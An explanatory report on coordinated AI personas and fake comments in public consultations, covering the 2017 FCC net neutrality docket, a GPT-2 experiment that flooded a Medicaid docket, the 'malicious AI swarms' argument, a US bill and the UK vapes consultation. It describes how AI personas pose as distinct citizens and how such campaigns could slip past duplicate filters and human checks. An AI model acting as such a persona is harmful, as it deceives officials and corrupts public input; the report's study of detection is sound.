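# Coordinated AI Personas in Public Consultations, Online Deliberation and Citizens' Assemblies

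## Deliberative forums, AI personas and what a forum infers from its participants

Public bodies in many countries ask citizens for their views before making decisions. A ministry publishes a draft rule and invites written comments. A city puts short statements online and lets residents vote on them. A parliament convenes a hundred randomly selected people for several weekends of study and debate. In all of these procedures, organizers assume that each contribution comes from a separate person.

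The assumption that each participant is a distinct human being has become easy to break, because one operator can now run many AI personas. An AI persona is an account or participant whose words come from an AI system and which the operator presents as a distinct human being. What the personas damage depends on what the organisers were trying to learn: how many people hold a view, what reasons there are for it, what a representative sample of the population thinks, or what people conclude after arguing with one another. Most organisers want to learn more than one of these, and they do not always say which.

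### What four kinds of forum take from their participants

In a public consultation, a public body invites anyone to give their views on a proposal. US federal agencies do this through a process called notice and comment, which *Adoption of Recommendations* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021) describes. An agency announces a proposed rule and lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant material it receives, and courts have required agencies to show that they responded to any comment raising a significant issue. The procedure does not require a tally. The US government's *Commenter's Checklist* tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters.

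Many comments in consultations are testimony. The same checklist encourages people to mention relevant experience, with "fisherman" among its examples, and to describe how the rule would affect them. An invented fisherman who reports a collapsed catch gives the agency false evidence, and the agency cannot tell from the text alone that he is invented. The Administrative Conference of the United States makes a similar point about comments filed under other people's names, which lose informational value especially when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge of a situation. If a consultation collects only reasons, a fake commenter does little harm beyond wasting the staff's time, because an argument about the cost of a filter is as good or as bad whoever wrote it.

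The number of comments can also matter. According to the checklist, public support or opposition may help guide important policies. The Administrative Conference declined to say how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side, but it recommended that published totals include identical comments. Anyone can then quote those totals as a measure of opinion.

Opinion-mapping platforms work with votes instead of essays. The best known is Polis, which its makers describe in the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*. Participants submit statements of fewer than 140 characters, which the software shows semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. An algorithm sorts the voters into clusters of people who vote alike and identifies the statements that all the clusters agree on. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 such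 conversations, the largest with 33,547 participants, and observed that facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely present the clusters as a finding about a public. He doubts this inference even when every voter is real, because the software can report only two to five groups, and the convener writes the opening statements and largely decides who hears about the exercise.

Personas would distort the map. Suppose 300 real participants fall into two groups, and most people in both groups agree with a statement. An operator then adds 150 personas that all vote the same way and reject that statement. The software may show three groups, one made up entirely of personas, and drop the statement from the list of points of agreement. Gelauff removed two conversations from a collection of 271 because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. These removals can't be used to estimate how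 often people cheat, because the exports he worked from are anonymous and conveners choose whether to ask participants to log in.

Participants in a discussion forum answer one another, whether on a council's message board, in a comment thread or in a social media group that officials happen to read. The discussion may have no official result, but it changes participants' views, as when someone reads a neighbour's account of a dangerous crossing and comes to support a speed limit. A persona in such a forum influences real people, who carry their altered views into votes and comments under their own names. This makes the damage hard to reverse. An agency can restore its consultation record by deleting fake comments, but a moderator who deletes a persona's posts cannot restore readers' earlier opinions, and anything those readers have since written is sincere.

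Unlike an open consultation, a mini-public is a small group of citizens selected to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, typically 50 to 200 people meeting over several sessions. Organisers choose members by lot (sortition), usually with quotas for age, sex, region and similar traits. In an assembly of 100 for a country with 50 million adults, each member represents half a million people. An impostor would take the place of someone the lottery should have seated, and would then have days to try to influence the other 99 members.

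Getting a seat in a citizens' assembly is much harder than posting a comment, especially when members meet in person. It is easier to influence the material an assembly receives. According to Gelauff, Austria's 2022 national climate assembly, the Klimarat, ran alongside five Polis conversations that engaged more than 5,000 people and served as input. His account gives no sign of tampering, but open conversations like these let outsiders influence a closed assembly without having a seat in it.

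### Astroturfing, coordinated inauthentic behaviour and Sybil attacks

Astroturfing, one of several older terms that cover parts of this conduct, means making a campaign run by a few interests look like a spontaneous public movement. It can be done with real people, as when a company secretly pays 500 residents to send letters.

The term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" comes from social media moderation. Broadly, it means accounts acting together while hiding their coordination or who runs them. Meta's policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, is narrower. False identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators' main aim be to manipulate public debate. It applies the policy regardless of content or ideology, so a network can break it even if everything it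 posts is true.

A Sybil attack is one actor taking part under many identities in a system that assumes one identity per person. Someone who votes under three identities in a Polis conversation has carried one out, even if they have no accomplices and aren't imitating a movement. The term comes from computer science. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes networks that protect data by spreading it over several machines, so that no single hostile machine can do much harm. That protection fails if one machine poses as several. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

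Two steps of John Douceur's proof in "The Sybil Attack" apply directly to consultations. If a system requires some effort for each identity, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can hold ρ identities. If the system also checks identities one after another instead of all at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new identity, so the number has no limit. A consultation that stays open for two months and asks everyone for a thoughtful paragraph meets both conditions. The effort it requires is writing the paragraph, and an AI system has reduced that to almost nothing, even for someone who wants to submit a thousand.

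### AI swarms and manufactured consensus

Cheap identities are only part of the worry. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* with 22 authors, describe what could happen once the identities also work together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
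2. They coordinate toward common objectives, but vary their tone and content.
3. They adjust in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what humans reply.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate across platforms.

For public consultations, an AI swarm can be defined more loosely as a set of AI personas that have lasting identities and memory, pursue one goal together and adapt to responses. The personas need not operate across several platforms, because a campaign may target a single council website. They may also have a human supervisor, since supervision would not make the campaign less deceptive.

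The second property most clearly separates swarms from older botnets, which repeated the same message on a schedule. Investigators have usually caught coordinated accounts because the accounts behaved too much alike to be independent. Agents that write in different voices and post at different hours lack much of that similarity.

Schroeder and colleagues' central argument is about what they call synthetic consensus. A swarm plants the same claim in many separate communities, worded in each community's own style, and adds likes. Members of each community see support from people who seem unconnected, and they adjust their own opinions because people follow what their peers appear to think more than they follow evidence. Some pass the claim on, and the apparent majority gains real members. Schroeder and colleagues link this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the pooled judgement of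 many people can beat that of experts. Pooling works only if the judgements are independent, and a swarm's many judgements all come from one source.

The paper labels its routes to democratic harm "conditional claims" that may materialise, particularly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Much of its account of what swarms can do is also conditional. A single adversary "could" run thousands of personas, and swarms "may" come to optimise themselves through millions of small trials. The developments it treats as established are more piecemeal, and none is a swarm with all five properties. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and a pro-Kremlin network has filled hundreds of websites with duplicate articles apparently meant for the programs that gather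 AI training data.

The main historical case that Schroeder and colleagues cite counts against their argument. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to human operators being costly and slow, limits that AI would remove. But if the problem was that the posts reached so few people, making them better and cheaper would not by itself have solved it.

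AI personas do not face this problem of reach in a government consultation, because officials have a duty to consider the submissions they receive. Consultations also lack the recommendation algorithms and advertising markets to which the article ties many of its predictions. The article's point about independence therefore applies best to consultations. Its remedies are also mostly for platforms: continuous detection with public audits, optional warning labels for users, simulated swarms to test detectors, stronger proof of where content comes from, an international observatory to share evidence, and measures to make manipulation unprofitable.

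### Counting one report ten times

In *Against Bot Democracy*, a political theory paper published in *Perspectives on Politics*, Tanasoca (2019) examines why independence matters when a citizen weighs other people's claims in making up her own mind. When several people report the same thing, each report is new evidence if the person making it has judged the matter for herself. A report that merely repeats another adds nothing, and a listener who does not notice the repetition will count the same evidence twice, which Tanasoca compares to counting one person's vote twice.

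An official wants to know whether a factory is polluting a stream, and at first thinks it as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each resident who reports is right with probability 0.6. A report of pollution is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the factory is polluting as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent reports of pollution multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the official should be 98% sure. Ten copies of one report multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, so if she mistakes them for independent reports, she will be 98% sure when she should be 60% sure.

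Personas can be weaker evidence than copies, because a copied report at least originates with someone who looked at the stream. If the operator would have made the personas report pollution whether or not there was any, their reports are equally likely in both cases, so any number of them multiplies the odds of pollution by exactly 1. Personas can also cancel real evidence. Suppose 50 honest residents report independently, 30 that the stream is polluted and 20 that it isn't. Each report of pollution multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each denial divides them by 1.5, so the net effect is again 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1. Ten personas who deny the pollution bring the official's odds back to 1 to 1, where they were before any of the residents reported.

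Defenders of deliberation can object that it is about weighing arguments, so the number of people who voice one should not matter. Tanasoca accepts this for small groups whose members can question each other at length, but people hear most claims in other settings. They often cannot judge a factual claim from its content alone, and then it is reasonable to ask how many competent people have reached the same conclusion separately. A civil servant with 20,000 comments and no chance to question anyone is in much the same position. Psychological research that Tanasoca cites adds to the problem, since a message heard from several people comes to seem both familiar and widely shared, and each impression makes listeners more inclined to believe it.

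She also gives an example from a formal consultation. The United Nations reviews the human rights record of each member state and invites reports from non-governmental organisations. In the first round, some states set up their own organisations, which sent in numerous reports, many of them identical, to drown out the independent ones. Reviewers could spot identical texts, but they would not have had that clue if each report had been worded differently, as a language model can now easily do.

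Tanasoca states the argument's limits. It concerns matters of fact, but political judgements also involve values. It is about what an individual should believe, and she insists that it gives no ground for denying anyone a vote. Independence is also a matter of degree. Neighbours who read the same newspaper are partly repeating it, but if they have thought about what they read, their agreement still adds some evidence.

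Form letters show why it matters whether an organiser wants evidence or a count of preferences. A thousand residents who sign the same letter about a stream supply roughly one piece of evidence about it, but all of them want something done, and a count of preferences should include them all. A thousand AI personas add neither evidence nor people whose preferences should be counted.

### Automation, assistance and invention

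News reports and official statements often put all of this under "bots" or "AI comments". Three quite different things go by those names.

| Case | Who composes the words | Is there a real person who holds the view and agreed to send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated form-filling | Often a human campaigner, once, for everybody | Unknown until someone checks |
| AI-assisted writing by a consenting person | An AI system, on that person's instructions | Yes |
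| A persona with nobody behind it | An AI system, on the operator's instructions | No |

Automated submission by itself does little to show whether comments come from real people who agreed to them. The Administrative Conference of the United States notes that the US government's comment website lets organisations use software to submit comments in bulk. A program that files 5,000 forms may be delivering letters from 5,000 willing members, using names from a purchased list without those people's knowledge, or making the names up.

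People have also long had help with wording their comments. An essay in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* argues that officials should not dismiss a comment because it borrows language from a campaign group, since wealthy companies pay professionals to draft theirs. The comment should be judged by whether it conveys the individual's views. By that standard, a resident who tells a chatbot what she saw at the stream, reads the result and sends it has made a genuine report, worth the full factor of 1.5. Schroeder and colleagues likewise suggest that openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language.

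The Administrative Conference sorts difficult comments differently, into mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes from software instead of a human. This covers comments from the invented fisherman and may well cover those from a real one who let a chatbot do most of the writing. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it, regardless of how the text was produced.

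The same model can write the same paragraph for a real resident and for a persona, so an agency trying to remove fake submissions from a consultation cannot identify them by their wording. It needs information about the sender. If it discards whatever looks machine-written, it will also discard contributions from real people, many of whom needed help with writing.

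## Fake comments in US federal rulemaking, from the 2017 net neutrality docket to now

US agencies were receiving comments under false identities before AI could write convincing text. The largest known case, in 2017, involved no language model. It is also the best documented, and it prompted much of the current official advice to agencies.

### How a comment enters a rule

Federal agencies issue many of their binding rules through notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, covers the procedure as the tax authorities use it:

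1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. It opens a comment period. The median was 61.5 days for ten proposed tax rules that GAO picked at random.
3. Staff gather the comments in a docket, the file for that rule. Most agencies use the shared website regulations.gov, which accepts anonymous comments.
4. The agency publishes the final rule together with its response to the comments.
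5. The rule takes effect, in general at least 30 days later.

The fourth step gives comments their legal force. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials told GAO that taxpayers have asked courts to strike down rules because the agency did not deal with comments properly. If 10,000 people send the same letter saying that a filter costs too much, and one engineer writes that it fails in cold weather, the agency has two points to answer, and it may reject both if it gives reasons.

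Marcum and Paine, who both once answered public comments as federal officials, confirm in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies also do not need to have someone read every copy of a form letter. Texifter, a comment-software company, quotes advice to that effect from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure.

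The Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the announcement for a panel of scholars and officials, describes a "major disconnect" between a public that tends to treat commenting as voting and regulators who value comments only for technical information. Faking comments in bulk exploits the public's view of commenting more than the way the law treats it.

### The net neutrality docket

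In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received about 22 million comments. Marcum and Paine count 19.77 million published comments across all rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov up to November 2026. That total excludes the FCC's docket because the agency runs its own comment system.

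New York Attorney General Letitia James published the findings of her investigation into the 2017 net neutrality docket in May 2021. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press in *New York Attorney General*. According to The Daily Beast, about 8.5 million fake comments came from a campaign by the broadband industry and 9.3 million came from elsewhere, for a total of 17.8 million, or 81% of the 22 million comments.

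According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), an industry coalition called Broadband for America paid $4.2 million to generate and submit its comments, or about 49 cents each. It hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit real supporters of repeal with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, they made up the responses and attached real consumers' names without their consent.

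A 19-year-old college student in California who wanted to keep the net neutrality rules sent 7.7 million of the other 9.3 million comments, using automated software and invented identities. Investigators could not establish who sent the remaining 1.6 million.

Both operations relied on automation, but the lead generators fabricated the consent of real people, while the student made up the people themselves. Marcum and Paine describe the flood of comments to the FCC as largely the work of a "bot-farm scheme". That description fits the student's comments much better than the industry's, where the deception began with the claim that a consumer had signed up.

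Published totals also differ because writers count different things. In *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, who had advised the Administrative Conference on the subject, put the number of comments submitted under false identities at 9.3 million. Their figure excludes the industry's 8.5 million comments, which also carried the names of people who had not sent them. Under the Administrative Conference's definition of a falsely attributed comment, the total should include both groups.

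The 2017 net neutrality docket contained many clues that comments were fake. Balla and colleagues report that only about 6% of the comments were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. A consulting firm traced about a third of the comments to temporary or disposable email domains. Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, said that some 500,000 had come from Russia. A language model would have removed the duplicate wording by writing each comment differently, but an operator would still have had to disguise the timestamps and email domains by other means.

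The effect of the fake comments is much less clear than how their senders made them. The repeal went through, and the two floods of fake comments were similar in size and on opposite sides. The industry campaign's comments were meant to help provide "cover" for the repeal, according to an internal planning document quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The FCC had already proposed the repeal by then, so the organisers were paying to make it look popular, not to give the FCC new arguments.

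James's office investigated three of the subcontractors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, and obtained $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits from them, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and it did not find that they had broken the law.

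### Two early tests with language models

In October 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, showed how a language model could be used to fake public comments. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), describes an attack on a real docket, in which the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. This was a consultation on a state's application, not a rulemaking, but the comment form posed the same problem.

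Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on comments about Medicaid. His program wrote and submitted 1,001 comments, and he stopped once they made up more than half of the 1,810 in the docket. He then told the agency and withdrew them. In a separate test, he asked people to sort his comments from real ones, and they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The senders in Weiss's test did not exist, so his comments are an early case of AI personas in a government consultation. His reader test was limited because people judged single comments by their wording. An official who could see all 1,001 together, with their arrival times, might have noticed a pattern that no single comment showed. Models have improved so much since 2019 that the result on wording would surely be stronger today, but the test provides little evidence about whether officials could detect fake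 comments from other clues.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested instead whether officials would respond to machine-written mail. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) reports their 2020 field experiment, in which they sent 7,132 state legislators 32,398 emails written as if from constituents. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the others. Legislators answered the AI-written emails slightly less often, a statistically significant gap of about two percentage points.

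A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but not that the legislator saw it or that anyone changed a vote. The experiment is still useful here because legislators, unlike agencies, are free to consider how many letters they receive for or against a bill. An office that logs 40 letters against a bill has learned something about the district if 40 constituents wrote them. The AI letters got replies almost as often as the human ones, which suggests that staff were not filtering them out.

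### AI in the tax dockets

By 2023 agencies were receiving AI-written comments that were not part of an experiment. In August of that year the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule on reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and its docket now holds 44,821 comments. GAO's auditors read the submissions and confirmed that some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that the agency had been "spammed" with AI-written text that would drown out their own concerns.

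These comments are easy to mistake for a persona attack, but commenters who mention having used a chatbot appear to be real people who had help. In its account, GAO reported no finding that anyone invented commenters in this docket and gave no estimate of how many comments AI wrote. IRS officials said in January 2026 that they had no means of identifying comments written with AI, so the IRS could not supply an estimate either.

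Agency officials told GAO that AI affects their work because it writes a different comment for each person, even when everyone is making the same point. The agency has software that groups duplicates and near-duplicates. It helped with the digital assets rule, but staff had used it on only about five proposed rules, and for some others they thought sorting by hand was quicker.

A proposed rule on hydrogen tax credits, published in December 2023, drew 29,989 comments, many of them from templates that interest groups had given their members. When comments share a template, the agency has only a few distinct letters to read, along with a long list of names. An AI-assisted campaign of the same size could produce 29,989 differently worded comments, which someone would have to compare before learning that they make the same few points.

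GAO recommended that the IRS write policies for identifying, recording and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. The Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines reflect long experience with mass comments and are deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject, and it kept the recommendation.

### Suspected fakes in 2026

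Two dockets drew accusations in the summer of 2026, but neither accusation shows that AI personas took part. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on retirement accounts. Some carried the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the supposed commenters and found five cases in which people said they or their relatives had not submitted comments.

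Five cases show that some comments were false, but they can't support an estimate for all 12,000 because Bloomberg did not reach a random sample. The comments appear to follow five templates with no variation in the text, which suggests ordinary form-filling more than AI. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen firms and groups that supported the rule who was behind the comments, and none claimed to know.

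The other case concerns a rule that would make transgender people list their sex at birth on firearm paperwork. Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) relays reports by two smaller outlets, The Advocate and Assigned Media. Daily comments rose from roughly 1,000 to over 1,800 in the last days of the comment period. An anonymous reviewer called the patterns "clearly fraudulent", and Assigned Media reported signs of machine writing in nearly all the suspect comments.

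This evidence is weak because a rush before a deadline is normal, and signs of machine writing could equally come from real supporters using a chatbot. Nobody has identified the sender, despite the article's headline. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask a random sample of the named commenters whether they had submitted the comments.

### Advice, and a bill in Congress

In June 2021, weeks after the New York findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a non-binding recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Conference suggested that agencies use software to group duplicates, flag computer-generated comments, and consider whether to post only one example of identical comments. It also suggested that agencies let people whose names appear on comments they did not send ask for those comments to be anonymised or removed.

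The advice on removing names directly addresses what the lead generators did in 2017, but it doesn't help against invented people, because nobody exists to complain. The advice on flagging assumes that an agency can recognise a computer-generated comment, and the IRS says it can't. GAO notes that the recommendation predates the public's routine access to AI. The Administrative Conference reopened the subject on October 26, 2026, when it requested comments on how agencies should process comments.

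Congress has a bill on the same problem, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9643. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 13, 2026. It would require agencies to do the following:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible", when a comment arrives, that a human being submitted it
- label comments that belong to a mass campaign, where they can reasonably tell
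- publish a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments, within a year for the policy itself and a further 60 days for putting it online

No one in government now has figures on how common computer-generated comments are or how they affect rulemaking. GAO would have two years to report on both.

Higgins's original text would also have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with the number of copies, much as the Administrative Conference had suggested. The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which drops that option. Both versions call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process", and neither would change how agencies consider them.

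The House Oversight Committee approved an amended bill on July 22, according to its *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The vote was 24 to 19, with only Republicans in favour and only Democrats against, according to Legis1. Higgins told the committee that he had changed the text to meet the minority's concerns. In August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed the committee vote as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then.

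The bill's main safeguard, a check that a human is submitting each comment, would work well against automated mass submission. If the student in 2017 had needed ten seconds to pass the check for each of his 7.7 million comments, submitting them all would have taken almost two and a half years of nonstop work. But the check does not verify that the submitter is the person named on the comment, or detect whether the same person has already commented under 50 other names. Someone could paste in 200 AI-written comments at one a minute in less than three and a half hours and pass the check every time, because a human is in fact submitting them.

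The bill's definitions cause a second difficulty. Its definition of a computer-generated comment closely follows the Administrative Conference's, so a comment that a real resident asks a chatbot to write would fall under the same agency policy as one from an invented resident. The bill has no separate category for false attribution, the central offence in the 2017 case. It also leaves open whether an AI system can itself take part in a consultation, whereas a 2026 California law excludes AI from the meaning of "member of the public".

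### Does the number of comments matter?

A regulator could argue that even a million fake signatures change nothing because agencies weigh reasons, and there is decent evidence for this. IRS officials told GAO that their legal duties are the same however many comments arrive, and that the two large dockets did not substantially alter their timetable. They had enough staff and finished both rules. In 2020, Balla and colleagues interviewed staff at four rulemaking agencies, including the FCC and the Environmental Protection Agency. They concluded that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were not a crisis, and they knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules.

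This evidence is mostly officials' own accounts of whether they were swayed, and Balla and colleagues did not choose their interviewees to be representative. The interviews also took place before most people could use a chatbot. Even so, the reply seems right on its narrow question. An agency lawyer drafting a rule that has to survive in court probably wouldn't change it because a form letter arrived 80,000 times instead of 8,000.

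However, people outside the agency do read the comment count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that until September 2026 anyone could inflate the total on regulations.gov with a single comment. The form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities their comment represented, and the site added the answer, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a land management docket, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

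Reporters had meanwhile cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal research grants as a measure of public interest, but the true number was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. The agency had no duty to consider the total, but the press, which is also the audience for "cover", used it anyway. This shows how little the legal rule protects public debate.

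Congress is another such audience, because its members are free to count constituents instead of weighing reasons. In 2025 it cancelled the digital assets rule, which the Treasury and the IRS had finished after answering the comments. GAO's account does not link that decision to the docket.

The reply also assumes that an agency can find the reasons among the comments. Duplicates are easy to set aside, but IRS officials said that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI wrote them. An operator who understood this would send 3,000 differently worded objections instead of a million signatures. Some would be new and plausible, and the operator would hope to delay the rule or to raise an objection that the agency failed to answer and a court would take seriously. Nobody has documented such an attack. Some agencies may use AI to sort the comments, but *AI's growing role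 in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that the technology could make their decisions harder to defend.

Published comments on regulations.gov rose from an average of about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 to 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine attribute the rise to a few dockets with very large, mobilised responses, which have become more frequent. AI can't be the main cause, since the growth began long before people could use it to write comments.

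Most dockets are tiny, though the large ones get the attention. Of ten tax rules that GAO chose at random, nine drew 129 comments or fewer, and five drew no more than 11. In a docket as small as those five, a dozen AI personas, each describing a small business that the rule would ruin, could make up most of the record. So few comments would not look suspicious, and an official who considered only the reasons given, not the number of comments, would still take the personas' reasons into account.

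## The UK consultation on disposable vapes, where 76% of responses were classed as automated

US agencies must respond to the arguments in the comments they receive, but they do not have to count how many people support each position. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted on smoking and vaping in 2023, it asked both tick-box and open questions and published the percentage of respondents who chose each tick-box answer. Anyone who wanted to sway the result could therefore shift these percentages by submitting tick-box answers alone.

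The consultation ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023. It covered a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, measures against youth vaping (including restrictions on disposable vapes), and fines for shops that sell to under-age customers. According to its official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the UK government received 118,756 responses. It classed 90,835 of them (76%) as fraudulent submissions by automated programs and analysed the other 27,921.

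Those totals had been public since January 2024. They became news in October 2026, when the journal *Tobacco Control* published *Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations*, a short report by Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath. They could describe what the flagged responses contained because they combined the government's published documents with data from a freedom of information request to the department.

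### Three answers out of 71

Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, count 71 questions on the consultation form, which had 27 boxes for up to 300 words of free text each. According to an account of the study on a news site, Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), none of the flagged responses contained any free text, and 90,833 of them answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of those 90,833 disagreed with restricting disposable vapes, and nearly all said they had heard of the consultation through social media. The third answer may have been to the compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry.

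Among valid respondents who answered the question about disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed that there should be restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% did not know. Maani and Gilmore calculated that 81.3% would have disagreed if the department had counted every response. The two results are consistent if about 26,800 of the 27,921 valid respondents answered the question, which is plausible because respondents could skip it. The table uses that estimate and treats all 90,833 flagged responses as disagreeing.

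| Answer | Valid responses | Flagged responses | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 21,333 (79.6%) | 0 | 21,333 (18.1%) |
| Disagree | 4,824 (18%) | 90,833 | 95,657 (81.3%) |
| Don't know | 643 (2.4%) | 0 | 643 (0.5%) |
| Total | 26,800 | 90,833 | 117,633 |

Among the valid responses, supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by about 16,500. The campaign submitted five and a half times as many false responses as it needed to produce a tie.

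The attempted interference was also careless, because almost all the flagged responses focused on a single question about disposable vapes, according to *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a press release from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath. A separate question asked whether the restrictions should take the form of a ban on sale and supply, and 69% of valid respondents agreed. If the flagged responses skipped that question, as the press release implies, the result would have stayed at 69% even with every response counted. The department would then have had figures showing that the public opposed any restriction on disposable vapes by more than four to one and also wanted to ban them.

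Even the clean figure of 79.6% describes only the people who chose to respond. Those aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population. The UK government nevertheless took the percentages as a sign of "widespread support", and its later consultation, *Tobacco and vapes packaging appearance and display*, calls the 2023 response "clear".

The department excluded the flagged responses, so they had no visible effect on policy. The government banned disposable vapes in June 2025 (*Young people's perspectives on vape access and policy*), and the broader Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. Nobody can say whether an apparent majority of 81.3% against restrictions would have stopped the ban. The government described the case for action as "finely balanced", but its reasons included litter, low prices and the appeal of disposables to children, which don't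 depend on how many respondents supported restrictions.

### How the department recognised them

According to the department, the data in the fraudulent responses was "incompatible with the survey flow" of people who completed the form by hand. The responses were often duplicated many times and arrived in quick succession from a few IP addresses.

Survey flow is the sequence of questions an online form shows each person. This form showed its questions about fines only to people living in England or Wales, so a record that gave a home in Scotland and answered a question about fines could not have come from someone clicking through the pages. A program that sends data straight to the server can easily create such records. The department has not disclosed which kinds of impossible record it found.

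This is stronger evidence than the other clues. Duplicates mean little when a response consists of three ticked boxes, since thousands of real people who cared only about disposable vapes could have ticked the same three. Students in a hall of residence may share an IP address, and a burst of responses can follow a popular social media post. But together, these signs are hard to explain if people filled in the form themselves.

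The department may have noticed the problem early. The update history of the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023) shows that four days after the consultation opened, the department added "IP address" to the list of personal information it collected. It gave no reason, so the change could have been a routine correction. On the closing day, the government cited around 25,000 responses, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Majority of public behind 'smokefree generation' plans, says government*. That is close to the final valid total, which suggests that officials had already set the flagged responses aside, unless most of those arrived in the last few hours.

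### What outsiders could not check

Maani and Gilmore first asked for all the responses, and the department refused because of the cost. They then asked for only those it had clearly identified as automated, and it refused again, treating the metadata and demographic data as exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover national security and law enforcement. When they asked for only the content of the responses, the department released a summary table and a data file.

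The researchers could see which boxes the senders had ticked, but not when the responses arrived, which addresses they came from, or how they departed from the survey flow, so they could not verify the classification. The department has a fair reason to keep its tests secret, since publishing them would help future senders pass them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from estimating how many real people's responses the department wrongly flagged as fake.

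Many real people's responses could, in principle, have been wrongly classed as automated. If a vapers' group had advertised a button on social media, and its server had filled in the form for everyone who pressed it, the records would have been the same. They would have come rapidly from a few IP addresses, would not have matched the survey flow, and would have named social media as their source. Every clue the department has published fits this explanation as well as it fits a program with no real respondents.

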